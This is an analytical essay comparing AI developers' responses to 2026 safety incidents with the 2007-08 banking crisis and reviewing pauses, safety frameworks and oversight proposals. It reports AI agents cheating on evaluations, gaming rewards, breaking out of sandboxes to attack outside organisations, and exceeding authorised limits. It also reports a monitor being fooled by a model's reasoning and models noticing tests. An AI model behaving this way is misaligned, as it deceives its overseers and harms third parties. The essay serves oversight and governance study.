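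The result depended on how METR scored the cheating. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, cheats on five and fails two. Its success rate is 30 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 80 per cent if it counts as success, and 60 per cent if the evaluator discards those five tasks. The table gives METR's actual estimates.

| How METR treated cheating | 50 per cent time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
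|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure |

METR did not consider any of these numbers robust. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* compares the problem to a bathroom scale that adds thousands of pounds when you put your boots on. METR still concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals and could not fully automate AI research, but it had to rely on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI supplied.

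METR drew some reassurance from the model's bad behaviour, because OpenAI had noticed and shared it. If OpenAI could catch cheating, it would probably also catch something worse, such as a model that only pretended to share its developers' aims. METR warned that it might worry more if later models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. This caution is sensible, but it makes a fall in detected cheating hard for developers to interpret. The model may have improved, or the monitors may have stopped working, and METR says that outsiders cannot tell which without deep access to a company's internal systems.

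Anthropic's assessment describes a monitor that failed in this way. The company tested whether several kinds of monitor would have caught its own incidents. Its new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, did so reliably. But a monitor that reviewed the chain of thought afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because it accepted the model's reasoning that the targets were simulated and no one was being harmed.

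### What the developers paused

Anthropic's decisions before July help show whether a developer will act on a warning when there is no victim or scandal. In February 2026, its staff saw signs of reward hacking, in which a model earns credit for tasks without doing them properly, during the training of a model called Mythos Preview. Anthropic discarded three days of training and restarted from an earlier version.

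By spring it was creating new training environments faster than it could check them. It also found that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's chain of thought, which might teach a model to hide its real reasoning. In April it stopped all changes to the training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10 per cent of them for repair.

The repairs were incomplete because human reviewers sometimes dismissed the automated flags as false alarms, which left flawed environments in use. Anthropic suspects that this contributed to the incidents it later disclosed. To investigate, it trained a model on 80 environments that rewarded cheating or could have. In simulations, that model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems, and none of the released models Anthropic tested behaved as badly. This is fairly good evidence that such flaws can cause the behaviour,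 but not that they caused the disclosed incidents.

After the July disclosures, Anthropic kept external cyber evaluations of unreleased models on hold until its partners had adopted new precautions. It also paused the riskier parts of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks, for several weeks. The company told Axios that it needed the time to install live monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026). Axios also reported that about 150 product engineers had moved to security and related work, but Anthropic said that effort began in April, so it was not a response to the incidents.

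OpenAI began stopping its ExploitGym evaluations on 19 July, and by 25 July it had halted all work on the model mainly responsible for the attack. It also paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release. The pause lasted two weeks, according to Forlini (2026), *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*. OpenAI said it used the time to strengthen security and move staff to safety work, and that this significantly set back its research. On 26 August its largest planned training run was still on hold, and the company was using smaller runs to check how its models behaved and whether its safeguards worked.

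OpenAI also now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This is a trigger, meaning a rule written beforehand that ties a particular event to a required action. After such an alert, the staff on call now need a reason to let an evaluation continue, whereas on 27 June they would have needed a reason to stop it.

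The new rules did not end the problems, and by 25 September OpenAI had announced a broader pause that covered training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The Press Trust of India traced the pause to an agent that got past internet restrictions during training on 20 September, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident in additional safeguards.

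Three days later Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October, because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits in internal tests. OpenAI made this decision before any customer had used the model, but the published reports do not establish whether a written rule required it.

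### What they released and which promises they loosened

Both companies have a safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities the developer tests for and what it will do if they appear. Anthropic had pledged in its framework to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. It dropped that pledge in a new version that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor and Transformer reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version relies more on published safety plans and regular risk reports.

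The reason for the change was competition. A developer that stops alone may lose ground to others that carry on, and the world may be no safer. In August, Anthropic made the related case for "a lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing" across the industry. The argument has some force, but no such mechanism existed when Anthropic gave up its pledge, and a leading developer in a close race will rarely have a significant lead.

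After February, Anthropic did more than its weaker promise required. It froze its training environments in April and stopped its cyber evaluations in July, both at its own expense. But these pauses lasted only weeks and affected only parts of its work, so they are little evidence of whether it would stop developing a model altogether if a competitor were about to overtake it.

The highest capability level in OpenAI's framework is "Critical". On 7 August the company said it could not rule out that a forthcoming model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached that level in hacking. OpenAI paused many tasks involving Astra until they met stricter security requirements, and gave safety work priority when restarting them. On 1 September it classified Astra as its first model to reach Critical in hacking. It began releasing the model two days later.

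OpenAI justified the release by pointing to restrictions on access. It said only a small group of testers would have Astra's full hacking abilities, and it built the public version to refuse advanced hacking requests. These restrictions may protect the public from customers who want to misuse Astra, but they are less relevant to the summer's incidents. In those incidents, nobody had asked the agents to attack outside organizations, and most customer safeguards were off because the work was internal. OpenAI's stricter security for its own work with Astra addresses that danger more directly.

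The table lists the main signs and responses. The last column includes only changes that the companies or the press have reported, so it may omit unannounced changes to internal rules.

| Sign | When the developer knew | When it became public | Response | Did a standard change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview games its rewards in training | February 2026 | By 31 August | Anthropic discards three days of training | Yes, it alters the training environments |
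| Anthropic's checks fall behind its new training environments | Spring 2026 | By 31 August | Freeze of about a month | Yes, new specifications and fresh approval of repaired environments |
| OpenAI's agents exchange messages and reach the internet | Late May (one team); 27 June (staff on call) | August | The evaluation continues | Not at the time |
| Agents take control of an internal OpenAI service | 5 July | August | Service taken offline; evaluations resume on 7 July | Partly, tighter access to that service |
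| GPT-5.6 Sol cheats too often for METR to measure it | June | 26 June | METR relies on other evidence | None reported |
| Agents attack Hugging Face | 19 to 20 July | 21 July | Evaluations stopped; two-week training pause | Yes, compulsory monitoring and the 30-minute rule |
| Claude breaches three organizations, from April onward | 23 to 24 July | 30 July | Cyber evaluations halted; riskier training paused | Yes, live blocking and rules for outside partners |
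| Claude breach of January 2026 | August | September | Search of 481 million transcripts | Yes, new tests before release |
| Agent enters the Medicare portal on 18 June | 11 August | 23 September (government told on 10 September) | OpenAI emails a public mailbox, then gives technical help | None reported for this case |
| GPT-6 Astra may be at the Critical cyber level | By 7 August | 7 August | Some work paused; release from 3 September with restricted access | Yes, stricter security for work on Astra |
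| Agent gets past internet restrictions in training | 20 September | By 25 September | Broad pause for the most capable models | Additional safeguards promised |
| GPT-6.1 Astra exceeds its authorized limits in tests | By late September | 28 September, through the press | October release shelved | None reported |

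## What the crisis does and does not suggest for AI developers

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to help build tools for slowing AI development, in case that became necessary. More than 1,200 people, including senior executives, had signed by the next day, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026).

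In September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned with a warning that AI could kill all humans. NDTV reported that he left before his equity vested, giving up the shares. Anthropic's chief executive then called for the industry to slow down, giving two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, which had sped up progress since about the summer, and in the Hugging Face attack, a swarm of agents had pursued a goal nobody had set. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

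These statements differ in how strong they are as evidence. Signing a letter takes much less commitment than buying a second home, as mortgage managers did in 2005, and the signatories asked only for the ability to slow down later. Coxon gave up shares, which is better evidence of sincere belief, though one resignation is little evidence about his colleagues. Amodei's forecast is more specific than Rajan's was in 2005 because it includes a mechanism and a date.

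### Revenue and the fear of being overtaken

The incentive theory fits the AI companies' finances well. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow, has had two profitable quarters in a row and is preparing to sell shares to the public. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that Anthropic has confidentially submitted a draft filing for the sale and that its rival xAI has raised $20 billion. Executives who can soon sell their shares have reason to care about this year's price, as those at Bear Stearns and Lehman did.

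Another problem, described in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), is that no company can safely slow down alone. Suppose two developers are each considering a pause that would cost the developer that pauses $10 billion. Each pause lowers the chance of an AI disaster by 2 percentage points, and a disaster would cost each company $400 billion, so each pause is worth $8 billion to each developer. The table shows one developer's expected gain in billions of dollars.

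| | Rival pauses | Rival carries on |
|---|---|---|
| Developer pauses | +6 | −2 |
| Developer carries on | +8 | 0 |

The developer gains $2 billion by carrying on, whatever the rival does. Both would be better off if both paused, but neither will pause alone, even if both fully believe the warning. Charles Prince had a weaker excuse at Citigroup, because a bank that stopped buying mortgages would at least have protected itself, while a developer that stops alone is still exposed to its rivals' accidents.

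The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 count against the theory, since both companies gave up research time. In November, Amodei (2026) claimed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had at many points given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead. The blogger thezvi, a frequent critic, accepts in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it loses something by doing so, but adds that at other times it doesn't.

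A slowdown could also require little sacrifice from the companies and do little good. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk, after backing Amodei's call, said research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which began in an internal evaluation.

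#### Whether the alarm is self-serving

In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto lists several ways readers interpreted Amodei's essay, including as marketing before the share sale. The article also reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins". China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold China back and preserve American dominance. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial racing makes the risks worse, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself.

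The suspicion of a profit motive is reasonable, because industry-wide limits on the pace of progress would benefit whichever company is ahead when they start. But a warning can be both profitable and true, as it was for the Goldman traders who bet against subprime mortgages. Profit is a poor explanation for the proposal's call for outside evaluators, who could publish findings that embarrass Anthropic, but a better one for its call for industry-wide limits.

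Kroll and colleagues reject "existential risk" from hypothetical future AI as a subject because they think it draws attention away from how harm arises in systems people already use. This is a fair criticism of arguments that rest only on hypothetical systems, but the break-ins of 2026 happened in real ones and involved the kind of organizational failure that Kroll and colleagues study. For example, an alert never reached the people deciding whether to restart an evaluation.

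### Confidence in tests

Developers' reliance on evaluations partly resembles the bankers' trust in their models. LiFO's *«Νομίζω ότι με δοκιμάζετε»* reported in October 2025 that in about 13 per cent of automated test scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed signs of noticing that the conversation was not natural. A model that notices this may behave better in tests than elsewhere.

Anthropic published that finding itself and said that its tests needed to look more like ordinary use. Developers have been much more open about such limits than UBS's CDO desk was. However, openness alone does not make a decision safe. A company also needs to act on the limits it knows about. Fitch was frank about its model's dependence on rising house prices but left its ratings in place. Anthropic's new tests and OpenAI's compulsory monitoring suggest that AI developers have sometimes acted on known limits, though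 only after the incidents.

The largest unsupported belief may be that developers can make very powerful AI safe in time. Amodei writes that he thinks it is possible and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. thezvi objects that Amodei does not explain why he believes this or how he would find out he was wrong. Lehman's analysts at least published a meltdown scenario with a probability and a predicted loss, so their customers could see which assumption to question. A developer's promise to stop would be more useful if the developer specified which test results would trigger it.

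Even good results for a model are weak evidence that the system around it is safe. Kroll and colleagues stress that accidents can happen even when every component works as specified, because the components can interact in dangerous ways. An evaluation of a model's honesty would not have revealed that an outside firm had accidentally connected Anthropic's test environment to the internet.

### Slipping standards or learned ones

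Anthropic's safety framework is the best evidence of normalization at an AI developer. In 2023 the company sorted models by AI Safety Level, with stricter precautions at each level, and promised to define the fourth level by the time it reached the third. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with third-level precautions. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company had by then set general capability thresholds for the fourth level, but not the detailed "warning sign evaluations" it had promised.

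Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. The main version history did not mention the dropped promise, though a linked file of text changes did. Nine months later the company also dropped its pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. Each change came with a stated reason and left Anthropic freer to continue, as Vaughan's theory predicts.

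The companies' working rules, however, have become stricter. OpenAI has required additional monitoring since July, and Anthropic can now block some dangerous actions as they happen. The growing number of disclosed incidents is also inconclusive, because both companies found several old cases only by searching their records.

We can tell whether a developer has learned or let its standards slip by asking what its new rule would have done in an earlier case. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for severe alerts might well have halted the evaluation on 27 June, so that looks like learning. Anthropic's weaker pledge lets it continue where the old one required a pause, so that standard has slipped. Anthropic may have had good reasons, since the old pledge could have let a less careful rival take the lead, but Lehman also had reasons each time it raised its limit.

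### Where the comparison fails

Greenwood and colleagues could put the chance of a banking crisis after certain booms at about 40 per cent because they had 50 crises to count. There are no comparable cases for AI, because nobody has lost control of an AI system on a catastrophic scale. That absence is only weak evidence that the risk is low. If powerful models had existed for four years, with a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe in each, there would still have been a 41 per cent chance of seeing none. The models so far have also been weaker than the ones that worry Amodei.

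Banks had creditors who constantly judged whether to trust them, and AI developers have no equivalent. The flight of lenders in August 2007 led the Federal Reserve to change its public view within ten days. Investors in an AI company care about its profits, most of which could survive harm to other people. The lack of a similar market signal matters less than it might seem, since the price of insurance against Lehman's default did not reflect the danger in June 2008. But it does mean that AI developers lack a source of pressure that forced officials to act in the financial crisis.

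From 2007, central banks stepped in as lenders of last resort after earlier judgements proved wrong. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, notes that no similar instrument exists for a misaligned AI system that has begun to spread, which makes precautions taken beforehand more important. AI capabilities also advance over weeks or quarters, while credit booms last for years, so AI supervisors have less time to think.

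Borrowers misstated their incomes and Lehman hid assets at the end of each quarter, but an honest examiner with the loan file could still learn how a loan was performing, because a mortgage does not change when someone examines it. An AI model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently, so a test that relies on watching its behaviour can fail even if the developer is honest and the testers are competent.

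AI developers and regulators have less excuse for keeping quiet about risks than financial officials did before the crisis. Officials feared that publicly ordering Lehman to raise capital would cause a run on the bank. Announcing that a model is dangerous does not make it more dangerous, unless the announcement helps attackers.

The comparison is also separate from the claim that AI investment is a debt bubble. Lenders could lose heavily on data centres even if every model behaved perfectly, and a model could escape control at a company with no debt. Financial trouble could still raise the risk of losing control of a model if it led a company to cut its safety staff.

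### Triggers, records and reserves

Lehman failed three liquidity tests in 2008, and nobody had agreed beforehand what should follow a failed test. AI developers would address this problem by setting triggers, which are rules that commit a company in advance to a specific response. For example, a trigger could require staff to stop an evaluation whenever an agent reaches the internet. The main weakness of a trigger is that the company can rewrite it when it becomes inconvenient. The company can also define the event so narrowly that the rule never applies, much as Lehman left the riskiest part of the Archstone deal out of its risk figures.

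A public log of every threshold change would make these changes harder to hide. Each entry could give the old wording, the new wording, the date, the reason and any model that was close to the limit at the time. With such a log, Lehman's directors might have seen how far the firm had raised its main limit in a year, and readers of Anthropic's policy would not have had to find a dropped promise in a separate file. A complete rewrite can make a log less useful, because few old clauses have a counterpart in the new text. A company can also keep two standards, as thezvi says Anthropic did when it wrote one framework to satisfy California's SB 53 and kept its own policy alongside it.

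Banks needed more capital to absorb losses. The nearest equivalent for a developer is spare time, computing power and staff. If a release schedule has four weeks of slack, a two-week investigation does not delay the release, so the person who asks for it does not have to justify lost revenue. Managers will be tempted to use the slack for something else. UBS put much of its emergency reserve into American mortgage securities, and a developer could count the same engineers as both its safety reserve and its product team.

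### An early-warning scheme modelled on bank rules

Mehta combines several of these ideas in a proposal for models that companies use internally. It borrows from Basel III, the international bank rules agreed after the crisis, and has two layers.

The first layer is meant to get warnings to people who can act on them. "Finders", such as a company's own testers or outside researchers, send reports in a standard format to a government coordinator. The coordinator ranks the reports by severity and passes them to one of four groups of "defenders", covering hacking, biological and chemical weapons, loss of control, and theft or sabotage of models. Each group has a written plan for responding, such as isolating a network or withdrawing access. The coordinator also looks for problems that appear at more than one company.

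This addresses the failure of 2007, when no agency could see how many banks had guaranteed the same kinds of vehicle. It might also have helped in July 2026, when OpenAI took four days to connect Hugging Face's disclosure with its own agents. A coordinator that already had a report of OpenAI's agents reaching the internet could have made the connection sooner. But someone would have had to file that report, and OpenAI's on-call staff had thought the evaluation could continue. The scheme would also begin as a voluntary pilot, and neither of the American agencies Mehta suggests as hosts can require reports.

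The second layer sets precautions according to three measures. The first estimates how much damage a misaligned model could do:

ECAR = *C* × *A* × *R*

ECAR stands for effective compute-at-risk. *C* is the computing used to train the model, counted in arithmetic operations. *A* is the model's autonomy and *R* is its reach into other systems, both on a scale from 0 to 1. A second measure adds up the hours experts have spent trying to make the model misbehave, with less weight for hours from testers who lack independence or full access. A third measure is a score from 0 to 1 for how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure.

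Mehta gives the example of a hypothetical model used by about 400 researchers inside a company. It took 3 × 10^26 operations to train, and the best estimates of *A* and *R* are 0.70 and 0.15, which gives an ECAR of 3.15 × 10^25. Because the company has disclosed only part of what the model can do, the scheme uses the top of each estimated range, 0.85 and 0.25. That roughly doubles the ECAR and moves the model into the strictest tier.

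| Measure | Invented model | Limit for the strictest tier | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECAR | 6.4 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^25 or more | In the strictest tier |
| Weighted hours of testing | 588 | At least 1,000 | Too little testing |
| Consistency of safe behaviour | 0.62 | At least 0.75 | Too fragile |

The company would have to stop the model from writing to software that other systems use, freeze the number of users, and bring in independent evaluators. Penalizing secrecy is a good feature, because banks in 2007 gained by keeping their guarantees out of sight.

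The numbers are illustrative, and a company could meet some of them without becoming safer. The model's own developer supplied 1,200 of the 1,680 hours of testing, and these count at 30 per cent. The developer could reach the required 1,000 weighted hours with about 1,400 more hours from the same team, without adding any outside testers. Fully independent testers with full access could make up the same shortfall in 412 hours. A model that recognizes when it is being tested could also score well on consistency.

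A more serious problem is that ECAR is very low for a powerful model in a sealed sandbox, because *R* is close to zero. Mehta adds a small minimum for *R*, but with a minimum of 0.05, for example, the invented model's ECAR would be only about a quarter of the strictest limit. The Hugging Face attack came from agents that OpenAI thought it had isolated. A company can be wrong about a model's reach, just as UBS was wrong about its super senior tranches, and that error will carry into the model's ECAR.

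Requirements would tighten when capabilities surge across the industry and relax in calmer periods. By contrast, value at risk loosened banks' requirements during the housing boom. Relaxing requirements in calm periods is riskier than tightening them in a surge, although Mehta argues that rules that relax are more likely to survive politically.

Mehta expects companies to game the measures, as banks did. The Basel rules responded to this problem by setting a floor. If the standard method gives a bank $100 billion of risk-weighted assets and its own model gives $60 billion, the bank must use at least $72.5 billion. Mehta proposes standard tables for ECAR that would work similarly. Mehta also acknowledges a deeper objection, that ratios and tiers could create an appearance of rigour without the conditions that make them work in banking. Mehta reports no trials, which would be the only way to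 answer this objection.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Amodei's plan begins with embedded evaluators, outsiders with roughly an employee's access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that the company had begun giving METR this access. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR staff have office space, company equipment and access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can demand narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public without revealing the redacted material.

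This addresses the SEC's dependence on what Lehman chose to report. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic compares the evaluators to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, though it admits that the parallel is imperfect. Lehman is a discouraging precedent because officials monitored it on site every day, but nobody used what they learned to make it change course. METR cannot order Anthropic to stop anything. Its right to publish partly makes up for this, and it has less reason than a bank examiner to fear that publishing will cause a run.

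Six people may also be too few. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said the six would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. Other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, which reviews biological and chemical risks, needs Anthropic's approval to publish. CNA carried a Reuters report that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, though Anthropic later became more flexible.

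AI developers pick their own evaluators and may also pay them, which could recreate the rating agencies' conflict of interest. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture for some of this work, while saying that pooled or government money would be better. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic says that each firm expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years and that no standards yet exist for what evaluators should see or how they should report. An evaluator that hopes to keep such a client has a reason to be lenient, because a developer that dislikes a harsh report can hire someone else next time.

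### Safety cases and audits required by law

OpenAI has proposed safety cases, which are written arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A safety case reverses the burden of proof that Vaughan described at NASA, where engineers had to show that a launch was dangerous. A safety case would also have made a CDO desk state in writing that its AAA rating depended on house prices not falling nationwide.

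People who write safety cases usually want to conclude that the system is safe. Kroll and colleagues describe how Boeing persuaded regulators to accept a new subsystem in its 737 MAX airliner by arguing that it had worked well in a military tanker. The airliner differed from the tanker in ways that Boeing did not explain to pilots, and fatal crashes followed. An AI developer could similarly argue that a new model is safe because an older one has a good record. Reviewers should therefore look first for the assumption that would do the most damage if false.

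Illinois's audit law, SB 315, makes outside checks mandatory, whereas a developer can withdraw a voluntary promise when competition intensifies. Political support for such laws grew after the summer's incidents. The New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026) called the agents' behaviour "a warning shot to us all".

An audit can still become a check of paperwork, as the SEC's supervision of Lehman did. An auditor who confirms only that a developer followed its own policy will pass one that follows a weak policy. A state law is also limited by the state's ability to enforce it, as examiners of subprime lenders knew well.

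### Protecting people who object

Richard Bowen and Madelyn Antoncic both lost influence after warning their employers. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says the three broke its rules on sensitive information, according to *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), Formosa Deportiva's repost of a CNBC report. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

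Outsiders cannot tell from these statements who is right, and a company needs to stop staff from leaking secrets. Giving employees a protected way to report specified safety concerns to a named outside body without permission could reduce the conflict. This would fail if the company could still dismiss them on another pretext, or if the body had no power to act. Kroll and colleagues would go further and reward "curmudgeons", people who habitually look for what could go wrong.

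Some employees already seem cautious about being identified. A first-day copy of the "Pacing the Frontier" list has 1,134 signatories, of whom 267 withheld their names (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). Some may simply value their privacy. But OpenAI publicly supported the letter's aim (thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*), and reporting a specific danger at one's own company would take considerably more courage than signing the letter.
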